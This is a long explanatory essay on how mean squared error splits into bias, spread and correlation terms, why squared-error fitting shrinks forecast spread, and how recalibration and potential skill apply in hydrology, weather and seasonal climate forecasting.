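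The missing association doesn't show up in the correlation term. A has a correlation term of zero, and so does someone who predicts all five amounts exactly. Their spread terms differ, at 2 for A and 0 for the perfect forecaster. The usual advice on Theil's proportions, as The Economics Network explains, is to look for bias and variance proportions near 0 and a covariance proportion near 1. A's variance proportion is 1 and A's covariance proportion is 0, so economists who follow this advice would notice the problem at once. Someone who reads the correlation term alone and takes a low value for a good result would miss it.

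Two people who both write 3 for every town will get the same score on any measure computed only from forecasts and outcomes, whatever each of them knows. This is true however the terms are grouped.

*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on large general-purpose forecasting models, makes this precise by splitting the MSE differently. It first specifies what information was available. The ideal forecast is then the average outcome given that information, known as the conditional mean. The MSE equals Q + σ², where Q, the avoidable part, is the average squared distance between the actual forecasts and the ideal ones, and σ², the unavoidable part, is the variance that nobody could have predicted from the information.

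The split gives a different result for A at each state of the forecaster's knowledge if, before the forecaster learns anything, each of the five amounts is equally likely to fall on any town.

| What the forecaster knows | Ideal forecasts | Avoidable part (Q) | Unavoidable part (σ²) | MSE of forecasting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall average | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Which two towns will be driest | 1.5, 1.5, 4, 4, 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
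| The exact amount in each town | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last column is the same in every row, even though nobody could have done better in the top row and the forecaster discarded a perfect forecast in the bottom row. Q can't be calculated from the record of forecasts and outcomes alone, because it depends on the ideal forecasts, and working those out requires knowing what the forecaster knew.

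This split holds only when the forecasts use nothing beyond the declared information. Otherwise, as the proof in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* shows, a cross term of either sign appears. For example, if we declare that B knew only the overall average, Q and σ² are both 2 and add up to 4, but B's actual MSE is 0.8. The difference of −3.2 is the cross term. It shows that B must have had further information, and so that the declaration was wrong, unless B was lucky. We can never detect a wrong declaration this way from A's forecasts, because they use no information about individual towns and are therefore compatible with every row of the table.

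### Should someone who knows nothing give the mean?

One could reasonably object to calling this a defect, because a forecaster with no information about individual cases should give the mean every time. On this view, A did the right thing and made no correlation error, so a correlation term of zero is correct.

The theory of scoring supports the first part of the objection. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Kling-Gupta linear regression*, explain that this means a forecaster who gives the true mean of the possible outcomes gets the lowest expected squared error. Varying the forecasts at random would only increase the error, as it did for the guesser with an MSE of 4.

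Standard statistical methods can also produce a constant forecast automatically. Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, finds the line with the lowest MSE on past data. Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that if the predictors have zero covariance with the outcomes, every slope is zero and the fitted model always predicts the mean. They leave the correlation undefined in that case and give a formula for it only when some covariance exists.

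A is also unbiased and efficient by Mincer and Zarnowitz's definitions. They called a forecast unbiased if its mean is right, and efficient if linear recalibration can't reduce its error any further. Recalibrating A could only replace one constant with another, and A's constant is already the right mean. In a footnote, however, they reserved the word "optimal" for forecasts whose only remaining error comes from shocks that nobody could have foreseen. Every optimal forecast is unbiased and efficient, they wrote, but the converse need not be true. We can't tell from the five pairs of numbers whether A is optimal.

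The objection is right about accuracy. If A had no information, an MSE of 2 was the best it could achieve, and the score is fair. But that doesn't mean A's forecasts correlate well with the rain, because accuracy and association are separate qualities, as in Murphy's list. A zero in the correlation term means good association only if the forecasts vary. If they don't, it is sensible to record association as "undefined" and look at s_f instead.

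Least squares can also produce a constant forecast from perfect information, although the objection assumes that such a forecast comes from someone with no information. Suppose five other towns lie across a valley, at 2 and 1 kilometres west of the river, on the river itself, and at 1 and 2 kilometres east of it. They get 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 centimetres of rain. The rainfall in centimetres is exactly the square of the distance in kilometres, so anyone who knows a town's position could work out its rain without error. But the covariance between position (counting west as negative) and rainfall is zero, because the two sides of the valley cancel. The least-squares line is therefore flat, giving a forecast of 2 centimetres for every town. Its MSE is 2.8, the full variance of the outcomes, and its correlation term is zero. The forecaster had all the information needed for an MSE of zero and did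 not choose a constant out of caution.

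## Why does minimising squared error shrink the spread of forecasts?

For the towns across the valley, position and rainfall had zero covariance, and least squares gave every town the same forecast. Most real forecasts have some positive correlation with the outcomes. Minimising squared error then gives forecasts that vary less than the outcomes, and the weaker the correlation, the closer the forecasts come to a constant.

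### The best spread for a given correlation

Suppose a forecaster can stretch or shrink the forecasts around their mean but has no way to improve their order. Then b and r are fixed, and s_f is the only thing left to choose. Murphy's grouping gives the best choice almost immediately:

MSE = b² + (s_f − r s_x)² + (1 − r²) s_x².

Only the middle term contains s_f. It is a square, so it can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero when

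s_f = r s_x.

The MSE is then b² + (1 − r²) s_x². B has a correlation of 0.8, so B's best forecasts have 80% of the spread of the outcomes. These forecasts lie on B's regression line and lower the MSE from 0.8 to 0.72. If r is zero or negative, the best s_f is zero, because a standard deviation can't be negative. That is why C did best by forecasting 3 for every town.

We can also see this by weighing the gain from each bit of extra spread against its cost. Compared with a constant forecast that has the same mean, forecasts with spread s_f change the MSE by

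s_f² − 2 r s_f s_x.

The first part is the error added by varying the forecasts, and the second is the error removed when they vary in the right direction. The removed error grows in proportion to the spread, but the added error grows with its square. Going from no spread to a tenth of full spread removes 0.32 from the error of B's forecasts and adds only 0.02. Going from nine tenths to full spread again removes 0.32, but adds 0.38. Some spread therefore lowers the error whenever r is positive, but full spread is too much unless r is 1.

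The World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* describes damped persistence as the best persistence forecast in the least-squares sense. If the last three months were 2 degrees warmer than normal, an undamped persistence forecast predicts that the next three will be too. Damped persistence first multiplies this departure from normal by the correlation r between the two periods, so a correlation of 0.3 gives a forecast 0.6 degrees above normal. If both periods have the same spread, s_x, damping reduces the forecast's spread from s_x to r s_x. The standard advises against ever using undamped persistence as a reference for scores based on MSE, because other forecasts beat it too easily.

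### Breaking even with climatology

An unbiased forecast beats climatology when the cost of its spread is smaller than the gain:

s_f² < 2 r s_f s_x.

Dividing by 2 s_f s_x, and writing α for s_f / s_x, gives

r > α/2.

To beat climatology, forecasts with the same spread as the outcomes need a correlation above 0.5, the threshold that the World Meteorological Organization mentions. Forecasts with half that spread need a correlation above only 0.25. A forecaster with correlation r therefore beats climatology at any spread ratio between 0 and 2r, and does best when the ratio is r. A seasonal forecast with a correlation of 0.3 has a skill of −0.4 at full spread, 0 at a spread ratio of 0.6, and 0.09 at a spread ratio of 0.3.

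Bias makes the condition harder to meet. At the best spread, the skill is r² − (b / s_x)², which is positive only if the bias is smaller than r s_x. A forecaster with a correlation of 0.8 can have a bias of more than half a standard deviation of the outcomes and still beat climatology. With a correlation of 0.1, a bias of a tenth of a standard deviation cancels the whole advantage.

### What the three terms show at the best spread

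Putting s_f = r s_x into the grouping with a spread term gives

spread term = (1 − r)² s_x²
correlation term = 2r(1 − r) s_x².

The spread and correlation terms add up to (1 − r²) s_x², and the correlation term makes up 2r / (1 + r) of that total. The table shows both terms for unbiased forecasts, as multiples of s_x², along with the MSE the same forecasts would have at full spread.

| Correlation r | Spread term | Correlation term | Correlation term's share | MSE at best spread | MSE at full spread |
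|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 95% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 89% | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 67% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 46% | 0.91 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 18% | 0.99 | 1.80 |

The correlation term is 0.18 in both the top row and the bottom row, even though one forecaster knows a great deal about the outcomes and the other knows almost nothing. The term is largest at a correlation of 0.5 and falls towards zero on either side. As the correlation drops below 0.5, the factor 1 − r keeps growing, but the best spread shrinks proportionally faster.

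Using these terms to decide what to fix can make forecasts worse. In the bottom row, the spread term makes up 82% of the error, but stretching the forecasts to full spread raises the MSE from 0.99 to 1.80 times the variance of the outcomes. The spread term falls by 0.81, while the correlation term rises by 1.62. This one-to-two ratio holds for every r, because going from the best spread to full spread removes (1 − r)² s_x² of spread error and adds 2(1 − r)² s_x² of correlation error.

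In Murphy's grouping, the bottom forecaster's conditional bias is zero, so the forecasts are scaled correctly, and all of the error is variance that they leave unexplained. Granger and Newbold's objection to making the standard deviations equal applies most strongly to a forecaster like this one.

### River models fitted to squared error

The derivation assumes that a forecaster can rescale the forecasts freely. A forecaster can't do this with a river model, because its flows depend on parameters such as how much water the soil holds and how quickly it drains. We therefore need experiments to find out whether minimising squared error shrinks the spread of such a model's flows.

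Gupta and colleagues tested it on 49 river basins in Austria, each between about 110 and 690 square kilometres. They used a simple model that estimates river flow from daily rain and temperature, and calibrated it by adjusting six of its parameters to match five years of observed flow. They calibrated the model twice for each basin, once to minimise squared error and once to maximise the Kling–Gupta efficiency, a score that combines separate penalties for errors in correlation, spread and mean. They then ran both versions on three further years.

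The two methods gave almost the same range of correlations across the basins but very different spreads. The simulated flows had a standard deviation within 10% of the observed one in every basin with the Kling–Gupta efficiency, but in only 18% of basins with squared error. The squared-error versions mostly had a spread ratio close to their correlation, as the formula predicts, and their flows still tended to vary too little in the three later years. The Kling–Gupta versions stayed centred on the observed spread in those years, though with much more scatter between basins.

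The results did not fit the formula exactly. On the Zaya River, minimising squared error gave a correlation of 0.71 but a spread ratio of 0.87. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model's structure and its data limit which combinations of these values it can reach.

In three basins, changing the calibration target improved the correlation, the spread and the mean but lowered the squared-error skill score. The table below shows one of these basins, the Pitten River. The first three rows and the last row are published values, and the others follow from Murphy's formula.

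| Pitten River, calibration period | Minimising squared error | Maximising Kling–Gupta efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation r | 0.863 | 0.866 |
| Spread ratio α | 0.899 | 1.004 |
| Simulated mean / observed mean | 1.028 | 1.016 |
| r² | 0.745 | 0.750 |
| Conditional bias, (r − α)² | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| r² − (r − α)² | 0.743 | 0.731 |
| Skill score | 0.742 | 0.730 |

The slightly higher correlation adds 0.005 to the skill. But as the spread ratio moves towards 1, it moves away from r, which adds 0.018 to the conditional bias. The reduction in the error of the mean is far too small to offset the difference. Someone who saw only the skill scores would conclude that the second version was worse, although it matches the observed flows better on all three properties that Gupta and colleagues examined.

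The model's parameters often changed little. In 14 of the 49 basins, no parameter moved by more than 10% of its allowed range. The changes typically made the simulated rivers respond faster to rain, with higher peaks and quicker falls. Tyralis and Papacharalampous suggest that the parameters changed little because the model's inputs were highly correlated with the flows. In a linear model with one predictor, fits to the two scores converge as that correlation approaches 1.

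In *On the choice of calibration metrics for “high-flow” estimation using hydrologic models*, Mizukami, Rakovec and colleagues (2019) tested how this affects flood estimates in a larger experiment with more complex models. They calibrated two models for 492 basins across the United States and tested them on ten years not used for calibration. Squared error gave the worst estimates of the yearly peaks among the scores tested. Many hydrologists had expected it to work well for floods, because the largest errors usually occur at high flows and squaring gives them extra weight. Switching to the Kling–Gupta efficiency reduced the typical peak error by about 5 percentage points in one model and 10 in the other, but lowered the squared-error skill score by 3–10%.

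Both models still tended to vary too little in the test years, with median spread ratios of 0.83 and 0.94, and both still underestimated the size of floods. Even when Mizukami and colleagues calibrated directly on the average yearly peak, the better model underestimated the flood expected once in 20 years by almost 20% in the typical basin. Squared error is therefore not the only reason for low peaks.

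Hydrologists still routinely use MSE or the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency to judge their models, despite decades of criticism, according to *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026).

### Smoother weather maps

Weather modellers have a similar complaint. The slides from NCEP/EMC, whose division of MSE into a mean part and a pattern part came up earlier, also work out how the pattern part depends on the forecast's spread across the map. With perfect correlation, the pattern error is lowest at full spread. With a correlation of 0.5, it is lowest at half the true spread, and with zero or negative correlation, it is lowest for a completely flat map. For a correlation of 0.4, the slides give these errors as multiples of the true variance:

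| Spread ratio | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern error | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The slides label the forecast with realistic variance "better" and the smoother one "worse", and conclude that the score penalises good forecasts. Yang (2015) presented the same analysis and conclusion at a conference, in *Decomposition of Model Forecast Errors*. Dividing the MSE by the true variance or using Murphy's skill score doesn't help, because both only rescale the MSE, so forecasts of the same observations keep the same ranking.

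Whether the realistic map is better depends on its use. At a correlation of 0.4, a map with full spread has a larger error than a flat one, so the smooth map is better for someone who wants the value for their own town. But a model developer wants a simulated atmosphere that behaves like the real one. A change that weakens the model's winds could lower the MSE without improving the position of any storm, and the developer would mistake the lower error for progress.

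The centre's comparison shows how to guard against this. It had judged tropical wind forecasts almost entirely by root mean squared error, even though the correlation for wind is much lower than for the height of pressure surfaces and drops quickly as forecasts extend further ahead. Near the top of the troposphere, the finer version of the model had a smaller pattern error, its wind patterns were better correlated with the observed state, and its winds varied more. The slides present the improvement as credible because smoothing could not have produced it.

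They recommend reporting the correlation, the spread ratio and the error in the mean alongside the MSE, and they advise against using root mean squared error at all for extended and seasonal forecasts, where correlations are low. The World Meteorological Organization uses a skill score based on MSE for seasonal forecasts, but a reader can at least use the separate figures for r, α and b to see whether a good score comes with very smooth forecasts.

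### Two regression slopes

The regression line used so far predicts outcomes from forecasts. We can also draw the line that predicts forecasts from outcomes, and the two lines have different slopes:

slope of outcomes on forecasts = covariance / s_f² = r / α
slope of forecasts on outcomes = covariance / s_x² = r α.

Their product is r², so both can equal 1 only if the correlation is perfect. The table compares three ways B can choose the spread while keeping the mean at 3.

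| B's spread ratio | Slope of outcomes on forecasts | Slope of forecasts on outcomes | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (equal to r) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 1.25 (equal to 1/r) | 0.64 | 1 | 1.13 |

With the smallest spread, if B forecasts 4.6 centimetres for a town, the line for outcomes also gives 4.6, so a resident can take the forecast at face value. But for a town that gets 5 centimetres of rain, the line for forecasts gives only 4.28. Wet towns tend to get forecasts that are too low and dry towns forecasts that are too high, even though towns given the same forecast get that amount of rain on average.

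With the largest spread, by contrast, a town that gets 5 centimetres has a typical forecast of 5, but a resident who sees B's highest forecast, now 5.5, should expect only 4.6.

Gupta and colleagues took the Pitten River model that minimises squared error and plotted observed flow against simulated flow, then simulated against observed. The first plot has a slope of 0.96, close to the ideal of 1, and the second has a slope of 0.77. When the model simulates a flow of around 10 cubic metres per second, a few much larger real floods average out against many slightly smaller flows. But when the real flow exceeds 10, the simulated flow clearly tends to be too low. Gupta and colleagues recommend the first slope for forecasting under normal conditions, and the second for asking, "If a flood occurs, can we forecast (simulate) it?"

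Duc and Sawada (2023), in *A signal-processing-based interpretation of the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency*, use the second direction, treating a simulation as the observations plus noise. If the noise is unrelated to the observations, the slope of forecasts on outcomes is 1 and the spread ratio is 1/r, as in the bottom row for B. An unbiased simulation then needs a correlation above about 0.71 to have positive skill, which agrees with the condition r > α/2. Regressing observations on simulations has an advantage for someone acting on a forecast, who knows the forecast but not yet the outcome, although Duc and Sawada see no advantage in it over the reverse.

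### When is shrinkage a fault?

Shrinkage is correct if the user wants the average outcome given the available information. Tyralis and Papacharalampous show this with a simulation in which they know the true relation. They generated a million outcomes by multiplying a random predictor by 0.6, then adding 1 and noise. The outcomes had a variance of about 4.36, of which the predictor accounted for only 0.36, and the correlation between predictor and outcome was about 0.29. Least squares recovered the small predictable part, so its forecasts had a variance of about 0.36. No forecaster with the same information could have done better on squared error, because the remaining variation was noise.

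They also fitted the line that maximises the Kling–Gupta efficiency. This method multiplies the least-squares slope by 1/r, about 3.5 here, which raises it from 0.6 to about 2.1. The forecasts then vary as much as the outcomes, with the same mean and correlation as before. By their formulas, the MSE rises from 4.0 to 6.2, well above the 4.36 of climatology. The larger slope greatly exaggerates how much of the outcomes' variation the predictor can explain.

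Giving forecasts full spread increases the squared error less when correlation is high. The increase is (1 − r)² s_x², which is 0.51 times the variance in that simulation but only 0.01 times at a correlation of 0.9. Tyralis and Papacharalampous saw the same pattern when they predicted daily flow in ten French rivers from the flow on one or two preceding days. Least squares always had the better squared-error skill on the data used for fitting, but the gap narrowed as the predictions became more accurate.

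Shrinkage does harm when someone treats the forecasts as a realistic record of what could happen. An engineer who designs a flood barrier from a long series of simulated flows needs the right number of large floods, and a series of expected values contains too few. Tyralis and Papacharalampous describe a choice between "variance reduction" and "variance replication". They sensibly leave it to the person who will use the forecasts, since each side of the dispute is right about a different use. They add that modellers should know in advance which score will be used to evaluate their forecasts.

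An engineer can also restore the missing variation by adding random errors to the forecasts instead of stretching them. Mizukami and colleagues drew errors at random from those the models had made at similar flows during calibration and added them to the simulated flows, repeating this 100 times for each basin. The spread and the peaks became more realistic, whichever score they had used for calibration. But they drew the errors without regard to the order of the days, so the correlation with the observed flows fell.

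In the ideal case, forecasts with the best spread have a variance of r² s_x², and their errors have a variance of (1 − r²) s_x², which equals the forecasts' shortfall from the full variance, s_x². Adding independent random errors of that size brings the forecasts to full spread, but it doubles the expected MSE and lowers the correlation from about r to about r². For B's best forecasts, the MSE would rise from 0.72 to 1.44 on average, compared with 0.80 if they were stretched to full spread instead.

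## How can one tell a forecaster who knows little from one who says too little?

Forecasts may vary little because the forecaster has little information or is more cautious than the information warrants. If the forecasts vary at all, linear recalibration can help to tell these cases apart. It fits a straight line to past pairs of forecasts and outcomes, then replaces each forecast with the outcome that the line gives for it.

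### Recalibration step by step

Suppose B moves every forecast 99% of the way towards 3, giving 2.99, 2.98, 3.01, 3 and 3.02. B's MSE is then 1.968, barely below A's 2. Anyone who saw only these scores would conclude that B had almost no idea which towns would be wet.

First, regress the outcomes on the forecasts:

slope = covariance / s_f² = 0.016 / 0.0002 = 80
intercept = mean outcome − slope × mean forecast = 3 − 80 × 3 = −237.

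The next step is to interpret the slope and intercept. If the slope were 1 and the intercept 0, users could take the forecasts as they are. A slope above 1 means the forecasts vary too little for their correlation, a slope between 0 and 1 means they vary too much, and a negative slope means they tend to be higher when less rain falls. With B's slope of 80, a difference of 0.01 centimetres between two forecasts corresponds to an expected difference of 0.8 centimetres of rain. The intercept is harder to interpret because it is the line's value for a forecast of 0 centimetres, which is far from any forecast B made. B's intercept is −237 even though its mean forecast is exactly right.

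Finally, replacing each forecast f with −237 + 80f gives 2.2, 1.4, 3.8, 3 and 4.6, the same values as the line through B's original forecasts. The MSE falls to 0.72.

If C squeezes the forecasts in the same way, C's MSE is 2.012, only 0.044 above B's. C's slope is −30, and recalibration lowers C's MSE only to 1.82. The two forecasters looked almost equally uninformed before recalibration, but their MSEs differ by 1.1 after it.

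But if B rounds the squeezed forecasts to whole numbers, or even to one decimal place, all five become 3. Rounding removes the differences in the second decimal place, which held everything B knew about the towns. The slope is then 0/0, like A's correlation, and recalibration can't recover those differences. Small disturbances do similar damage, because recalibration multiplies them by 80 too. If random noise with the same spread as B's squeezed forecasts were added to them, the correlation would typically fall from 0.8 to about 0.57, and no linear recalibration could restore it.

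If a forecast really is constant, we have to get more information from the forecaster. A computer model may have unrounded output, and a person can rank the towns from driest to wettest.

### Potential skill

A forecaster's potential skill is the skill score after the best linear recalibration on the same data. It equals r², whatever the original mean and spread. B's squeezed forecasts have an actual skill of 0.016 but a potential skill of 0.64, so B says too little. A forecaster who knows little, with a correlation of only 0.126 and the best spread for it, would have an actual and potential skill of 0.016.

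The idea comes from a dispute about how to interpret correlations in weather forecasting. Forecasters often correlate predicted and observed anomalies, which are departures from the long-term average. Murphy and Epstein argued from their decomposition that the square of this correlation measures potential rather than actual skill. They applied the decomposition to a small sample of forecasts of the height of pressure surfaces, made 1 to 10 days ahead. In forecasts made more than about 4 days ahead, actual skill was well below potential skill, mainly because of conditional bias. These forecasts still included weather features that were no longer predictable, so the gap came from too much variation rather than too little.

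The slope shows which of the two faults a forecaster has, but not how much the forecaster knows. *Common Verification Methods*, a guide from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, plots marine wind forecasts for 0 and 36 hours ahead. Between the two, the correlation falls from 0.789 to 0.595 and the regression line becomes flatter. The guide correctly treats a horizontal line as a sign of no skill, but good forecasts that vary too much can also give a fairly flat line, because the slope is r/α. B's squeezed forecasts give an almost vertical line with a correlation of 0.8.

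A gap between actual and potential skill can also arise when a forecaster aims for a different score. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, compared 32,400 versions of a model that forecasts the output of solar panels a day ahead. They measured skill by root mean squared error, relative to a mixture of climatology and persistence. The version with the lowest squared error had a skill of 36.1% and a potential skill of 36.4%. The version with the lowest absolute error had a skill of only 33.7% but a potential skill of 36.1%, so it contained nearly as much information about the weather. Mayer and Yang warn that badly biased forecasts can also have high potential skill, so potential skill can't replace the actual score for someone who has to use the forecasts as they are.

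### The economists' test

Economists use the same regression to test whether forecasts need correcting. Mincer and Zarnowitz tested the joint hypothesis that the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. They described a correction that first shifts all the forecasts by the same amount to remove the bias, then rotates the regression line around the mean until its slope is 1.

One set of forecasts they examined was for American business investment in plant and equipment from 1953 to 1962. The forecasts had a standard deviation of 5.2 billion dollars, against 3.8 billion for actual investment, and the regression gave

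corrected forecast = 13.3 + 0.605 × original forecast.

By their figures, this correction would have removed 48% of the MSE, cutting the root mean squared error from 2.9 to about 2.1 billion dollars. The test rejected the joint hypothesis at the 10% level.

Forecasts can correlate highly with outcomes and still fail the test. One set of consumer spending forecasts had an r² of 0.995 but failed decisively because the forecasts were 8.8 billion dollars too low on average. Mincer and Zarnowitz point out that one should expect very high correlations when a series has a strong trend. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied the test to quarterly surveys of American forecasters that began in 1968. Inflation forecasts did very badly and tended strongly to be too low, while forecasts of several other variables did much better.

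A forecaster who knows a great deal can still fail the test, because failing means that a straight-line correction would have improved the past forecasts. Passing means only that the test found no clear need for correction. The forecaster with a correlation of 0.126 and the best spread would pass, and the test can't be applied to A. B's squeezed forecasts also pass, because five towns are too few to show the problem. Their test statistic is 2.6, and it would have to exceed 9.6 to reject them at the 5% level. Thirty pairs with the same means, spreads and correlation would give a statistic of 24, well above the threshold of 3.3 for that many pairs.

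### Predicting North Atlantic winters

Forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation are a prominent real example of good correlation with too little spread. The oscillation is a seesaw in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland that strongly affects how stormy, wet and mild European winters are. Forecasters run a climate model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the average of the runs, the ensemble mean, as the forecast.

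The ensemble mean should vary less from year to year than the real oscillation, because averaging removes the unpredictable part. We can check whether it varies too little by treating one run as the real winter. In a well-calibrated model, the ensemble mean predicts a single run about as well as it predicts reality. For the North Atlantic, it has often predicted reality better than single runs. Scaife and Smith reviewed this puzzle, the "signal-to-noise paradox", in 2018.

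Strommen and Palmer (2019), in *Signal and noise in regime systems*, cite forecasts by Dunstone and colleagues in which the ensemble mean had a correlation of 0.62 with the observations but only 0.18 with individual runs. In a large ensemble, the second number is also the spread of the ensemble mean divided by the spread of a single run. If single runs vary as much as the real oscillation, the spread ratio α is therefore 0.18, and the earlier formulas give the rest:

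| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Slope of outcomes on forecasts, r/α | 3.4 |
| Spread term / s_x² | 0.67 |
| Correlation term / s_x² | 0.14 |
| Actual skill, without bias | 0.19 |
| Potential skill, r² | 0.38 |

Recalibration would double the skill. Climate scientists call 0.62/0.18 the ratio of predictable components. Under the same assumption, this ratio equals the regression slope.

Smith and colleagues extended this in *Nature* in 2020 to forecasts of the average oscillation over the second to ninth years ahead. They used 169 runs from each of 46 start dates. The correlation between the ensemble mean and the observations was 0.48. It rose to 0.79 when they also averaged in the forecasts from the three previous start dates, which quadrupled the number of runs. They then multiplied the ensemble mean by a constant so that it varied as much as the observations.

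This multiplication can't have improved the correlation, so the whole rise came from the extra averaging. The multiplication does make the predicted swings realistic in size. At full spread, an unbiased forecast with a correlation of 0.79 has a skill of 2r − 1 = 0.58, slightly below the 0.62 it would have at the best spread. With the original correlation of 0.48, the skill would be −0.04 at full spread and 0.23 at the best spread.

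Smith and colleagues also used an amplified forecast to select runs. For each period, they kept the 20 runs whose oscillation was closest to that forecast and used them to predict other aspects of the climate. For rainfall in northern Europe, the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.72. Amplification changed which runs went into the average, as well as rescaling the forecast. According to Lab Manager, a trade magazine, the researchers found the models' signal so weak that forecasters need 100 times more runs than they otherwise would.

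The 46 start dates provide less evidence than they seem to, because the eight-year averages overlap heavily and a long trend can produce a high correlation by itself. In a different set of 269 climate simulations, which did not start from observed conditions, the correlation was 0.78 with similar averaging but fell to 0.30 after the linear trend was removed.

### Is the signal really too weak?

Comer, Scaife and colleagues (2026), in *Seasonal Predictions of the Winter North Atlantic Oscillation*, tested a British seasonal model with 132 runs for each of 23 winters. The ensemble mean had a standard deviation of 2.6 hectopascals, compared with 7.9 for single runs. Its correlation with the observations was 0.44, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 0.06 to 0.74.

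They estimated the model's predictable signal at 2.5 hectopascals and calculated that it would have to be 3.9 to match the correlation. Reducing the noise instead would have made the simulated winters vary too little overall, so they concluded that the signal needs to be stronger. Strengthening it would hardly change the squared error, though. If the real oscillation varies as much as the single runs, the actual skill is about 0.18 and the potential skill 0.19.

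The evidence also depends on which winters are included. When Comer and colleagues resampled the years, the model's signal was not too weak in 21% of the samples. The evidence was much stronger for the 11 winters with the most pronounced El Niño or La Niña conditions, where the correlation was 0.72 and the signal was too weak in over 99% of samples. In the 11 most neutral winters, the forecasts had no skill. Multiplying every forecast by the same factor would therefore also amplify the variation in neutral winters, which had no predictive value.

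Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, found that the signal-to-noise paradox can disappear with more data. In the 2026 revision, they examined forecasts up to 46 days ahead from the European weather centre's model. With 100 runs from each of 80 start dates between 2001 and 2020, the ratio of predictable components was about 1.5 for winter forecasts of days 16–45. The best calibration multiplied the ensemble mean by about 1.8, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 2.9. When they used a version of the same model with 10 runs from each of 3,120 start dates between 1959 and 2023, the ratio was close to 1.

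This is good evidence against a fixed defect in that model at that range, but it doesn't settle whether forecasts of whole seasons or decades have one. In *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts*, Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues (2024) report that a workshop of nearly 40 specialists found the puzzle still unsolved after a decade of debate. In long seasonal records, the paradox appears towards the end of the twentieth century but not in the middle decades, and a few winters with large swings dominate the result. Weisheimer and colleagues recommend regressing the observations on the ensemble mean as a simple check for a weak signal, because the ratio of predictable components is very sensitive to sampling error.

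Too few runs can also make a good model's forecasts look uninformative. An average of a few runs still contains much of their noise, which pulls its correlation with the observations towards zero. Comer and colleagues' estimates imply a correlation of about 0.15 for a single run and about 0.33 for an average of 10, compared with 0.46 for an unlimited number. *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components* (Roberts, 2026) describes how to correct for this by subtracting the leftover noise from the variance of the ensemble mean. When the signal is weak, the remaining variance can be negative, or the corrected correlation can exceed 1. Some software hides such results by forcing them into the permitted range. Roberts argues for reporting them, because they show that the data are insufficient to measure the signal.

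### How much of a correlation is luck?

Even with unlimited runs, a short record of outcomes makes r uncertain. If forecasts and outcomes are unrelated, the correlation across 30 independent pairs has a standard error of 1/√29, or about 0.19, so about one uninformed forecaster in 20 would have a correlation above 0.36 or below −0.36. An observed correlation of 0.3 over 30 years has an approximate 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.60. For the five towns, 8 of the 120 possible orderings of B's forecasts have a correlation of at least 0.8, so someone guessing the order would do as well as B about once in 15 attempts.

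Squaring r biases potential skill in the forecaster's favour, because the result can't be negative. When forecasts are unrelated to outcomes, potential skill still averages 1/(n − 1) for n pairs, which is 0.03 for 30 pairs but 0.25 for five.

A fairer test is to recalibrate each forecast with a line fitted only to the other cases. The climatological mean used for comparison must then also be calculated from only the other cases.

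| MSE | B squeezed to 1% | C squeezed to 1% | Mean of the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 1.97 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Line fitted to all five towns | 0.72 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Line fitted to the other four towns | 1.81 | 3.77 | 3.13 |

B's skill after recalibration falls from 0.64 to 0.42, so B still appears to know something. C's skill falls from 0.09 to −0.21, and the apparent gain from reversing C's forecasts disappears.

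Few users would have trusted that reversal anyway, because it would have meant preparing for less rain whenever C forecast more. A strong negative correlation over many cases can reveal a mistake, such as a reversed sign in a computer program, but when the correlation is weak and comes from only five towns, the climatology forecast is the better choice. Because r² is the same for r = 0.8 and r = −0.8, anyone who reports potential skill should also give the sign of r.

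### When the relation changes

Recalibration assumes that future forecasts will relate to outcomes as past ones did. Mincer and Zarnowitz offered their correction on the condition that the forecasting method and the process behind the outcomes both stay basically the same. This condition fails if a forecaster learns about the correction and starts making bolder forecasts, or if a new version of a weather model replaces the old one.

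Stretching forecasts wrongly can cost more than leaving them alone. If unbiased forecasts have m times the best spread, their skill is

skill = r² × [1 − (1 − m)²].

Roberts and Vitart found a factor of 1.8 for 2001–2020. If forecasts need this stretching and don't get it, m is 1/1.8 and they keep 80% of their potential skill. If they were already correctly scaled, stretching them by 1.8 leaves only 36%. For daily forecasts, the best factor varied between about 0.6 and 1.9 depending on how far ahead the forecast was, which Roberts and Vitart attribute to overfitting. They recommend testing any such correction on real-time forecasts that were not used to estimate it.

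## Does the same problem arise with probabilities of yes-or-no events?

Many forecasts give the probability of an event that either happens or doesn't, such as rain tomorrow. The outcome x is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and f is the stated probability. The MSE of these forecasts is called the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who proposed it in 1950. Because it is an MSE, it splits into the same bias, spread and correlation terms, and the correlation term is zero for anyone who always gives the same probability.

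The variance of the outcomes takes a simple form. Their mean is the base rate p, the share of events that occurred. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the average of x² is also p, so

s_x² = p − p² = p(1 − p).

This is largest, at 0.25, when half the events occur.

### Ten days, three with rain

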